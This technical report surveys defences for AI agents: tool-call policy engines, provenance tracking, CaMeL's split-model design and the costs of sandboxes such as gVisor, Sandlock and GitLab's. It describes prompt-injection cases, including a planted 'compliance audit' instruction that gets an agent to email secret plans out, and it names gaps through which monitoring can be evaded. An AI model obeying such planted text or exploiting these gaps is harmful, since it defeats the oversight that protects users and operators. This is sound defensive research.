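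That exception shows the drawback of ignoring untrusted text. If a user asks for "the tasks in my manager's email", Conseca has to write rules without using the email's contents, so the rules will either forbid necessary steps or allow too much. Progent can revise its rules after the email is read, but the email can influence the revision. The shop's complaints probably suit Conseca's approach, because most of them need the same few actions.

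*NOMOS* (2026) compares rules written by models with rules written by a person for an airline's customer service. A fairly small model, run on the company's own computers, turned the airline's written policy into 10 rules. A person wrote 16, and a larger commercial model wrote 15, one of which the system discarded because no call could satisfy it. Agents passed 47.6 percent of the tasks on a single attempt under the small model's rules, 46.4 percent under the larger model's, and 42.8 percent under the person's.

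The paper doesn't claim that the small model outperformed the person. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error was about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The small model had also drawn rules from only six of the policy's eight sections. The test didn't measure whether agents obeyed clauses that neither the model nor the person had turned into rules, so a model that skips a hard clause can look as good as a careful author.

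A reviewer can look for such gaps before anyone enforces the rules. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one rule, and that every rule has a basis in that policy. These checks are just as useful for the rules that Greenlight drafts.

### Customer-service rules and finished work

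Palumbo and colleagues also ran the test most relevant to the shop. Their system records what the agent has read and done, and a reference monitor, in Anderson's sense, checks each action against formal rules before the agent takes it. In the first version of the paper, average policy compliance in customer-service tasks rose from 48 to 93 percent across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

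That test used only six tasks, each chosen to provoke a particular violation, so 48 percent isn't typical for these models. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight because it was booked by accident, a reason the airline's policy doesn't cover, and then claims the reason is a change of plans. Agents without the monitor had the policy in their prompts and sometimes gave in. The monitored agents had no policy in their prompts and learned of the rules only when the monitor blocked something. They committed no violations, so the remaining 7 percent of runs presumably failed for other reasons.

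A later version, which calls the system FORGE, is more informative. It covers all 164 airline and retail tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark, with four attempts each and a newer Gemini model. This time every agent had the written policy in its prompt, so only enforcement differed. With enforcement, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks.

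Blocking actions can help an agent finish its work. The benchmark probably counts a forbidden cancellation as a failure, and an agent that is told why an action was denied can still offer the customer something else. Work of this kind therefore need not involve a trade-off between compliance and completion. However, the gain in the retail tasks was small, and Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules for a policy and a set of tasks that were already public.

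Rules can help only with failures that involve a forbidden action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records and related business software, scores these failures separately from unfinished work. Agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 percent of 2,640 attempts at tasks with explicit prohibitions, so even a perfect policy engine would have affected only the other 8.8 percent. Most of the agents' failures came from unfinished work.

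Agents can also break a policy by skipping a required step, such as checking a customer's identity. A rule can block a refund until the check has happened, but it doesn't give the agent the next step. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a company's policy into a map of the whole procedure. After each customer message, a separate verifier locates the conversation on the map and sends the agent the step that is due. In the paper's tests, this method had the best compliance with procedures and the lowest attack success rate of the systems compared. The same maps were also tried with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

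### Harm spread over several permitted calls

Conseca, like Cedar and Rex, checks each action separately, so it misses harm that several permitted actions produce together, as Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. A simple counter would catch repeated refunds or a flood of emails, but leaks of private data are harder to catch. The support agent is allowed to look up customers' addresses and send email, so if a hidden instruction leads it to email one customer's address to another, the rules allow both calls. A rule could search the email for the exact address, but it would miss the address if the model had reworded it.

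Palumbo and colleagues respond by tracking where information came from. Their system keeps a graph linking each event to the later events that depend on it, so a rule can refer to everything that may have influenced an action. Their main example is a rule that forbids sending an outsider a message influenced by both untrusted text and sensitive data.

One experiment tested this rule on an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini that could read classified files and send email. A document told the agent that a compliance audit required it to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent obeyed in all five trials. With the rule in force, it sent no plans out in any of five trials, and it also completed all five harmless tasks. Five trials are enough to show that the rule stops this attack, because it blocks such an email every time. The completion rate is much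 less certain, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55 percent.

The same rule would cause trouble in the shop:

1. The agent reads the customer's spreadsheet, which is untrusted.
2. It looks up her orders, which are sensitive.
3. The model writes a reply. It has the whole transcript in front of it, so the system has to assume that both sources influenced every word.
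4. The agent tries to email the reply to the customer, who is an outsider, and the rule blocks it.

The shop could make an exception for the address in the customer's own record. Each exception is another rule that someone has to write correctly, but without exceptions the agent couldn't answer anyone who sent an attachment.

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo with GPT-4o to measure how much rules on tool calls interfere with an agent's work. Their baseline agent repeated the user's request after every tool call, a simple defence that stops many attacks on its own.

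| Measure | Repeated request only | With provenance rules added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |

With no attack under way, agents completed only 33.2 percent of tasks under a stricter policy based on information-flow control, an older method that labels data and limits where data with each label may go.

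Whether the provenance rules are worth having depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contains an attack, then over 10,000 runs the rules would prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave about 2,100 more tasks unfinished. To justify the rules at that rate, a successful attack would have to do roughly 160 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That could be true of bank transfers but is unlikely to be true of calendar appointments.

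#### CaMeL: planning before reading

This problem is largely due to one model reading everything, so the system can't tell which text influenced which word of the model's output. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data and can't change that program. The quarantined model also has no tools, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), and a special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

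For the shop, the program might fetch the order, have the quarantined model extract the overcharged amount from the spreadsheet, and request a refund. An instruction in a cell to refund every purchase since January would have no effect, because the program contains one refund and the quarantined model can't add another. The cell could still supply a false amount. But the interpreter labels the amount as coming from the spreadsheet, so a rule could require a figure from the shop's own order records instead. The label applies only to that value, not to the whole conversation, so the program could still send an email with no untrusted content.

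*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss in task completion as modest. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas a developer can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools. Like Conseca, CaMeL has difficulty with tasks whose steps depend on what an email contains. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so the shop would need fixed limits on refunds with CaMeL too.

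Provenance rules also work only if the system monitors every route that data can take. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run arbitrary code could pass information through files or network connections that their system doesn't monitor. A script might write the customer table to a temporary file and read it back later without its label. They suggest using a sandbox to close these routes.

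### Attackers who have read the rules

Benchmark attacks usually have fixed goals chosen without knowledge of the rules, but a real attacker can adapt. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 percent. An attacker can't use persuasive text to overturn a policy engine's denial, but can try to influence a model that writes rules, or look for something harmful that the rules permit.

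Shi and colleagues tried to trick Progent's model into permitting the attacker's tools. They added sentences to the hidden instructions telling it to do so, and used an automated program to search for effective wording. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even when every expansion of permissions was approved. The test provides good evidence about manipulated updates but little about attackers who stay within the rules, for instance by asking for a refund just under the limit. Shi and colleagues also designed the defence they were testing.

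Conseca's results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Progent's main results from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Neither set of results is strong evidence of how often today's agents obey a hidden instruction or get stuck after a denial. When Progent was tested with Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5 percent. That is a large proportional reduction, but it prevents far fewer attacks than the fall from 39.9 percent with GPT-4o. The τ²-bench results, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are a better guide to current customer-service agents, though they don't cover hidden instructions.

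The shop experiment that would compare sandboxes with access rules could also settle this question if it used current models and several sets of rules. People would write some sets and models would write others, all from the shop's written refund policy. Attackers, some of them playing the customer, would try to do harm without breaking the finished rules, through repeated small refunds, private data in permitted emails, or false prices. Researchers would compare the results under each set of rules, with and without provenance tracking.

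The test would also need about 1,100 independent runs under each set of rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the completion rate from 80 to 75 percent. Repeating the same 50 complaints 22 times wouldn't be enough, because a rule that wrongly blocks one complaint would probably block it every time.

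## What each approach costs to configure and maintain

Developers tend to switch off a control that slows them down or takes too long to set up. Sandboxes and access rules both use machine time and people's time. People's time is harder to measure but probably matters more.

### Starting a sandbox for every command

Suppose a coding agent runs 200 short commands during a task, each in a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng compare how long several tools take to start. The last column multiplies their figures by 200:

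| Tool | One start | 200 starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | 1.2 seconds |
| Bubblewrap, or the similar tool firejail | about 30 ms | 6 seconds |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 20 seconds |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 40 seconds |
| Docker without administrator rights | about 300 ms | 60 seconds |

These figures come from Wang and Zheng, who made Sandlock, the fastest tool in the table. They explain their timing method only for Sandlock and a Docker installation with administrator rights, which took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Their Firecracker figure is close to Amazon's own figure of under 125 milliseconds. The ranking is plausible, because Sandlock only adds rules to an ordinary process, while Docker also has to prepare an image and namespaces. But the figures are too rough for choosing between gVisor and Firecracker.

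An extra minute matters less the longer the agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes the security of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, puts a model's reply at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. If each of the 200 commands follows its own reply, the agent waits 100 to 600 seconds for the model. Starting Docker for each command would add 10 to 60 percent to that wait, while Sandlock's 1.2 seconds would be hard to notice.

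### Keeping sandboxes open or ready

The agent could also start one Docker container and run all 200 commands in it. Starting the container takes 0.3 seconds, and passing each command to it adds a short delay. This is faster than starting Sandlock 200 times.

However, the commands now share files and processes. If the third command installs a hostile package, the package can leave behind a program that interferes with the remaining 197. The container also needs every permission that any command needs. As a compromise, the support agent could use one container per complaint, which would add 0.3 seconds to each customer's wait.

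Sandlock can also save time when the same program runs many times, by starting it once and then making restricted copies of it. Wang and Zheng made 1,000 copies in about 530 milliseconds, so 200 would take roughly a tenth of a second. This would suit running one script on 200 spreadsheets, but not running 200 different commands.

A company that runs sandboxes on Kubernetes can start them in advance. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presents this "warm pool" of sandboxes as a feature of the Agent Sandbox project. The software keeps a set number of sandboxes running, gives one to an agent on request, and starts a replacement. According to the Agent Sandbox documentation, the agent gets its sandbox in less than a second because it doesn't have to wait for Kubernetes to fetch an image and start a new pod. If gVisor itself starts in about 200 milliseconds, fetching the image and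 finding a machine probably account for most of the delay that the pool removes.

The company pays for the sandboxes even while they are idle. In the example in Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*, two idle sandboxes and two copies of a router each reserve a quarter of a processor and 512 MiB of memory. Together they reserve one processor and 2 GiB of memory before any agent has run a command.

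The pool has to cover the requests that arrive while replacements are starting. If the shop receives three complaints a second at its busiest and a replacement takes ten seconds to start, it needs about 30 waiting sandboxes, which reserve 7.5 processors and 15 GiB of memory. A smaller pool would make some customers wait for a normal start at peak times, while a fixed pool of 30 would sit mostly idle at night.

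### Speed while the code is running

Host-kernel sandboxes add little delay once a program has started. Wang and Zheng found that the database Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76 percent of its speed without a sandbox.

Sandlock's network rules add overhead when they name a host, because the supervisor then has to handle each message. Under such a rule, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That would slow a program that sends millions of tiny messages, but it is negligible for a call to a language model. Rules that only limit which ports a program may use add no overhead per call, because the kernel enforces them.

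gVisor's overhead depends more on the program. Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a network connection. Even in the worst case, that is one percent of the shortest model reply. He puts the slowdown for reading a file from start to finish at 20 to 40 percent, but argues that this hardly affects response times because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

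The comparison is reasonable for the support agent, which opens a few files per complaint, but less reassuring for a coding agent. A package installer that opens 200 connections one after another would take 0.4 to 1 second longer, and building a large project involves far more file operations than Maiti's agents probably perform. Maiti doesn't explain how he measured these figures, and he describes gVisor on Kubernetes as the design the company was still moving to. A team with long builds should time one of them under gVisor before adopting it.

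### Why developers do without a sandbox

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed developers about sandboxes before building one that runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Of the 80 people who answered, 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38 percent) currently used a sandbox, 7 had used one and stopped, and 35 had never tried one.

The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties most often:

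| Difficulty | Number of users |
| --- | --- |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Setting everything up again inside the sandbox | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox in the first place | 5 |

One possible networking problem is that an agent starts a web server inside the sandbox, but the developer's browser can't open the page because nobody has connected the sandbox's port to the host. Developers also have to set up tools, logins and personal settings again inside the sandbox, even though these already work outside it. In free-text answers, users asked for nearly invisible sandboxes and for ways to save a working set-up as a template.

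Difficulty explains only part of the low use, though. Among respondents without a sandbox, 60 percent had never considered one, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Turning a sandbox on by default might therefore protect more people than making an optional one easier to use.

Prasakis rightly treats the results as anecdotal. He recruited people through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech, where he wrote the paper. A third of the respondents work in security, so developers in general may use sandboxes even less. But 26 respondents used Codex, which has a sandbox on by default, and some of them may have answered no without knowing they had one. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

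#### Convenience and its price

Prasakis then checked five microVM sandboxes for Macs for 23 features related to the main complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. He wrote the tests and built one of the two top scorers, but he set the pass criteria beforehand and reported where his own product failed. For example, it can't yet block all internet access except to a chosen list of sites.

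Some of SideKernel's convenient features weaken its isolation. It automatically gives the agent access to the current directory, so the agent can delete anything in it. It also makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the host, which saves the developer a step but lets a malicious agent offer its own services there. Prasakis lists both as risks he accepted to make the tool easier to use.

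None of the five notifies programs inside the sandbox when a file changes on the host. Many development tools rely on these notifications to rebuild a program when someone edits its source, so a developer who edits code outside the sandbox may have to restart the tools by hand.

A sandbox can also lose its maintainer. Prasakis tried a sixth product, VibeBox, on two Macs and couldn't get it to work. Its public changes ran only from 7 to 18 February 2026. Anyone who had built a workflow around it would have to repair it or switch tools.

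### The time people spend on approvals

Without a sandbox, a person often approves each command. If a developer needs five seconds to read and approve one, 200 commands take nearly 17 minutes. The slowest tool in the first table adds one minute of machine time.

Constant approval prompts also wear down the developer's attention, as NVIDIA's team warned. A sandbox removes more of these prompts when its rules suit the task. If the allowlist omits the project's package server, every installation triggers another prompt. If it includes every site the developer has ever needed, the prompts stop, but the sandbox offers much less protection. Somebody has to adjust the list from time to time, and a few minutes of work may prevent dozens of prompts.

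### Keeping a sandbox working

A change to the agent, the image or the operating system can break a working sandbox. GitLab, a platform where companies store code and run automated jobs on it, has published many of the problems it has had with agent sandboxes. It uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which relies on bubblewrap on Linux.

In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default agent settings prevented jobs in new projects from starting. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the fault to the sandbox's network proxy. The sandbox was enforcing its rules correctly, but the agent had started using WebSockets, connections that both sides keep open to exchange messages, and the proxy didn't support them.

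Other faults waste time without stopping the job. For example, a project may list outside tool servers that the sandbox blocks. According to GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode*, agents kept trying to connect to these servers, which lengthened the job and filled its log with confusing errors.

Running an image as an ordinary user instead of an administrator is a standard precaution, but it also caused problems. GitLab's *Support custom images that run as non-root users in agent-config.yml* describes a job that couldn't open its working directory because an administrator account had created it. The sandbox's set-up command failed on such images for a similar reason, and GitLab's *Move SANDBOX_SYSTEM_DIR to /var/tmp for non-root image compatibility* explains that developers had to move its settings to a directory where any user can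 write.

Changing a sandbox's rules is sometimes easier than changing an agent's behavior. Models often write temporary files to `/tmp`, which GitLab's sandbox originally blocked. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposes permitting these writes because they match how models naturally behave and the directory lasts only as long as the job. The sandbox now permits them. Wang and Zheng likewise found that Python, Node.js and two other common tools ran unchanged in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary directories, but left less common tools to future work.

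#### Different machines and operating systems

Linux and macOS need different sandboxing code, so a team that uses both has to test its rules on both. Containers don't remove all of this work, because on a Mac they run inside a Linux virtual machine that someone must also install and update.

The configurations of identical machines diverge over time. Maiti's company produced three successively stricter machine images for its agents between 3 February and 9 March 2026. On 11 March, an audit still found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 credentials, and on two machines every program could read the file that stored the agent's secrets. Some machines also ran different versions of Node.js. The company fixed the four serious problems that day.

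The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. It saved people from checking each machine by hand, but Maiti acknowledges that this access made it the most valuable target in the fleet. He suggests that a conventional scanner, or separate systems for finding and fixing problems, might be safer.

#### Security patches

Every extra layer of isolation needs its own updates. The operator of a host-kernel sandbox has to patch the host's kernel promptly, because nothing else separates the code from the host. With gVisor, the operator patches both gVisor and the host's kernel. With a microVM, the operator patches the host's kernel, the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor. Both gVisor and microVMs add a second barrier, which gives some protection while a patch is pending.

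Images also contain software that goes out of date. SideKernel accepts only specific versions of its guest kernel and base system, which it identifies by a digital fingerprint. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different version, but a security fix reaches users only when somebody approves a new fingerprint. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* shows how to rebuild an image on a schedule to give agents a recent copy of a project's history. Scheduled rebuilds could also pick up security updates, as long as the base image receives them.

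### When a job runs without its sandbox

A failed job at least alerts somebody. It is more dangerous when a sandbox fails to start and the agent runs anyway.

According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a job can be sandboxed only if its image contains the sandbox software, it runs on one of the customer's or GitLab's job servers (called runners), and the runner lets it create user and mount namespaces. If any condition fails, GitLab by default runs the job without a sandbox and logs a warning. The job can then contact any destination the runner can reach, regardless of the customer's allowlist.

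The job may finish and produce exactly the result the developer wanted, so she has little reason to read the log. As GitLab warns in a guide to testing these rules, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." (A flow is GitLab's term for an agent's job.)

An administrator might sensibly turn off user namespaces on the runners to protect the kernel. But the sandbox needs them, so every agent job after that would run without its network and file restrictions and still succeed.

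GitLab made its sandbox generally available in version 18.8. In version 19.6, it added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. Administrators can apply this setting to every project at once, and individual projects can't turn it off.

The setting checks whether the job contains a command called `srt`, the name of the sandbox program. A project that uses its own image or a set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for those projects. It recommends also limiting the job's network access from outside the job, for instance with a firewall on the runner, which still works if the sandbox is missing.

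Set-up scripts create another security gap because they run before the sandbox starts, with access to the login tokens of the user who started the job. According to GitLab's security documentation, anyone who can change the script can influence what runs under a colleague's identity. GitLab advises teams to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to that file.

#### Checking what an allowlist permits

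A sandbox can start correctly and still permit too much. GitLab offers a ready-made allowlist of package registries and development sites so that customers don't have to find them one by one. It has well over a hundred entries, including all the addresses under `s3.amazonaws.com`, where any AWS customer can rent storage, so a script could copy a project's code to an attacker's account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that code could use the allowed sites to send data out.

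Allowlists set at different levels can also be confusing. In strict mode, GitLab uses only the administrator's allowlist. In flexible mode, it combines that list with the project's. A developer who adds a site in strict mode may spend an hour looking for a network fault, and a security team that mistakes flexible mode for strict mode gets no error when a project adds a site.

GitLab's guide suggests running a test job that prints what it can reach. It could try one permitted site, one forbidden site and one protected file. Teams should repeat the test after changing the image or the runner, because either change can disable the sandbox even if nobody edits its rules.

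Lists of IP addresses need more upkeep than lists of domain names. Large websites often change their IP addresses, and Maiti found that fixed network rules therefore needed either regular updates or software to track the changes. Developers also needed temporary exceptions for new services. Sandlock looks up addresses only once, at start-up, which works for a short command, but an address may go out of date in a sandbox that stays open all day.

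### The upkeep of access rules

To write rules for tool calls, a company first needs a list of the tools its agents can use. It then has to decide what each tool may do, turn those decisions into rules, and have somebody review them. *NOMOS* compared rules for an airline's customer service, and the person writing the rules needed 16 for one written policy.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a simpler system, in which an administrator sets each tool to always allow, always ask, or always deny. Projects can make these settings stricter but not looser. This takes little work because the settings don't check amounts or customer numbers, but it also means they can't limit the size of a refund.

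The remaining work depends on how a system treats a tool that has no rule. GitLab allows it by default, so a newly added tool works immediately and may go unreviewed. AgentCore denies it by default, so somebody has to write a rule before the agent can use the tool. Denying by default takes more work, but a missing rule then blocks a task, whereas under GitLab's default it could let the agent delete something unexpectedly.

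If the system that supplies GitLab's rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. The company loses the agent's work until somebody repairs the system, but no unchecked call goes through. GitLab's sandbox, however, lets jobs continue without protection unless the administrator has changed the setting.

#### Blocking legitimate work

A rule that wrongly blocks a call creates work for a person. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 legitimate refunds a day and a rule wrongly denies one percent of them. If each case takes staff ten minutes, they spend 100 minutes a day correcting the rule's errors. Halving the error rate would save 50 minutes a day, so an afternoon spent improving the rule would be recovered within a week.

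More ambitious rules can cost much more. The provenance rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested left about 21 more tasks in every 100 unfinished when no attack was under way. If people had to finish those tasks at ten minutes each, they would spend about 35 hours for every 1,000 tasks attempted. That labor would cost far more than the computing time of any sandbox discussed here, so many organizations would reserve such rules for their most sensitive tools.

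Some denials that look wrong are correct, and it takes time to tell them from real mistakes. An employee who handles a blocked refund has to check whether the customer qualifies before deciding whether the rule needs changing. If the shop rewards staff only for clearing the queue, they will probably ask for exceptions until the rule blocks very little.

#### Rules that go out of date

A rule can become wrong when the service it governs changes. The shop's Cedar rule permits refunds up to 1,000, assumed to be in dollars. If the payment service starts to measure amounts in cents, a $450 refund appears as 45,000 and the policy engine denies it. Customers complain, and the shop soon finds the fault.

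The reverse change, from cents to dollars, is more dangerous. A rule that capped refunds at 100,000 cents ($1,000) would allow refunds of up to $100,000 after the switch. Nobody would complain, because every legitimate refund would still succeed.

Similarly, the shop's second rule forbids refunds where the payment type is `gift_card`. If the service renames that type `giftcard`, the second rule no longer matches, and the first rule permits the refund. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of prohibitions applies here.

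The shop can catch all three faults by requesting a few test refunds, including some that should fail. It has to repeat these tests whenever its own rules or the payment service change. Somebody therefore has to follow the service's announcements, a small but permanent job that is easy to forget to reassign when that person leaves.

#### The delay a check adds

How much a check slows the agent depends mostly on who or what makes the decision:

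| Who or what decides | Delay for each check |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel, with a fixed port rule | None, according to Wang and Zheng |
| Sandlock's supervisor | About 35 microseconds for each network message |
| A second language model | About 0.5 to 3 seconds, if it is as slow as the models in Maiti's deployment |
| A person | Seconds if they are watching, possibly hours if they are not |

A policy engine at a gateway probably takes longer than the supervisor, because it may add a network trip, but less time than the second model, because it only evaluates a short rule. An agent that already waits a second for each reply could make several of these checks without a noticeable delay.

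This is a good reason to express decisions as fixed rules wherever possible. If the shop asked a second model to review every refund, the reviews would add 8 to 50 minutes of waiting per 1,000 refunds, and the shop would also pay to run the model. It could instead review only refunds above $500 this way and use a fixed rule for the rest.

### What a managed platform takes over

A company that wants gVisor sandboxes on Kubernetes without a ready-made system has to combine several parts itself. Pulumi, which sells cloud management software, lists these parts as gVisor support, a separate workload and network name for each agent, persistent storage, and software to keep sandboxes ready to use. The Agent Sandbox project packages most of this, but customers following Google's earlier instructions still had to install the project's controller and a router.

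Google's managed version needs less work. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*, customers who let Google manage the cluster can turn on Agent Sandbox with one option when they create the cluster. Customers who manage their own machines must also set up a group of machines with gVisor. Google Cloud charges nothing extra for the feature itself, but bills for the resources the sandboxes use, including those in the warm pool.

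Google Cloud also prohibits sandboxes on its service from using the host's network, opening directories on the host or running with full administrator privileges, according to a list of its prohibited settings. These restrictions help because security tests tend to find that loosely configured containers are easier to escape than carefully configured ones. However, customers may have to rewrite software that depends on the prohibited settings before it can run on the service.

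The table shows how the work typically divides:

| Work | Managed platform | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing and updating the isolation software | Most of it | Choosing when to accept some updates |
| The agent's image | A default image | Any custom tools, and their security updates |
| Warm sandboxes | Starting and replacing them | Choosing how many, and paying for them |
| Network access | Enforcing the allowlist | Deciding what belongs on it |
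| Credentials | Storing them and adding them to requests | Limiting what each one can do |
| Access rules | Running the policy engine and keeping its logs | Writing the rules and handling wrongful denials |

The customer's share of the work is mostly decisions that require knowledge of the business. Google can start a sandbox in under a second, but the shop has to decide whether its agent needs the whole order table. The shop also has to choose the refund limit that AWS can apply to every call through its gateway.

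GitLab's default image includes the sandbox software and common programming languages, so a team that uses it has little to maintain. A team that switches to its own image must install the sandbox software and three other programs that the sandbox needs, and keep them up to date. If it leaves them out, the agent runs unprotected by default.

A small team saves the most from a managed service, because a few engineers can't easily maintain kernels, images and a policy engine alongside their normal work. A large company may already employ people who do this, and it has more to lose from depending on one supplier. Both should budget for someone to review allowlists, credentials and denied calls for as long as the agents run.
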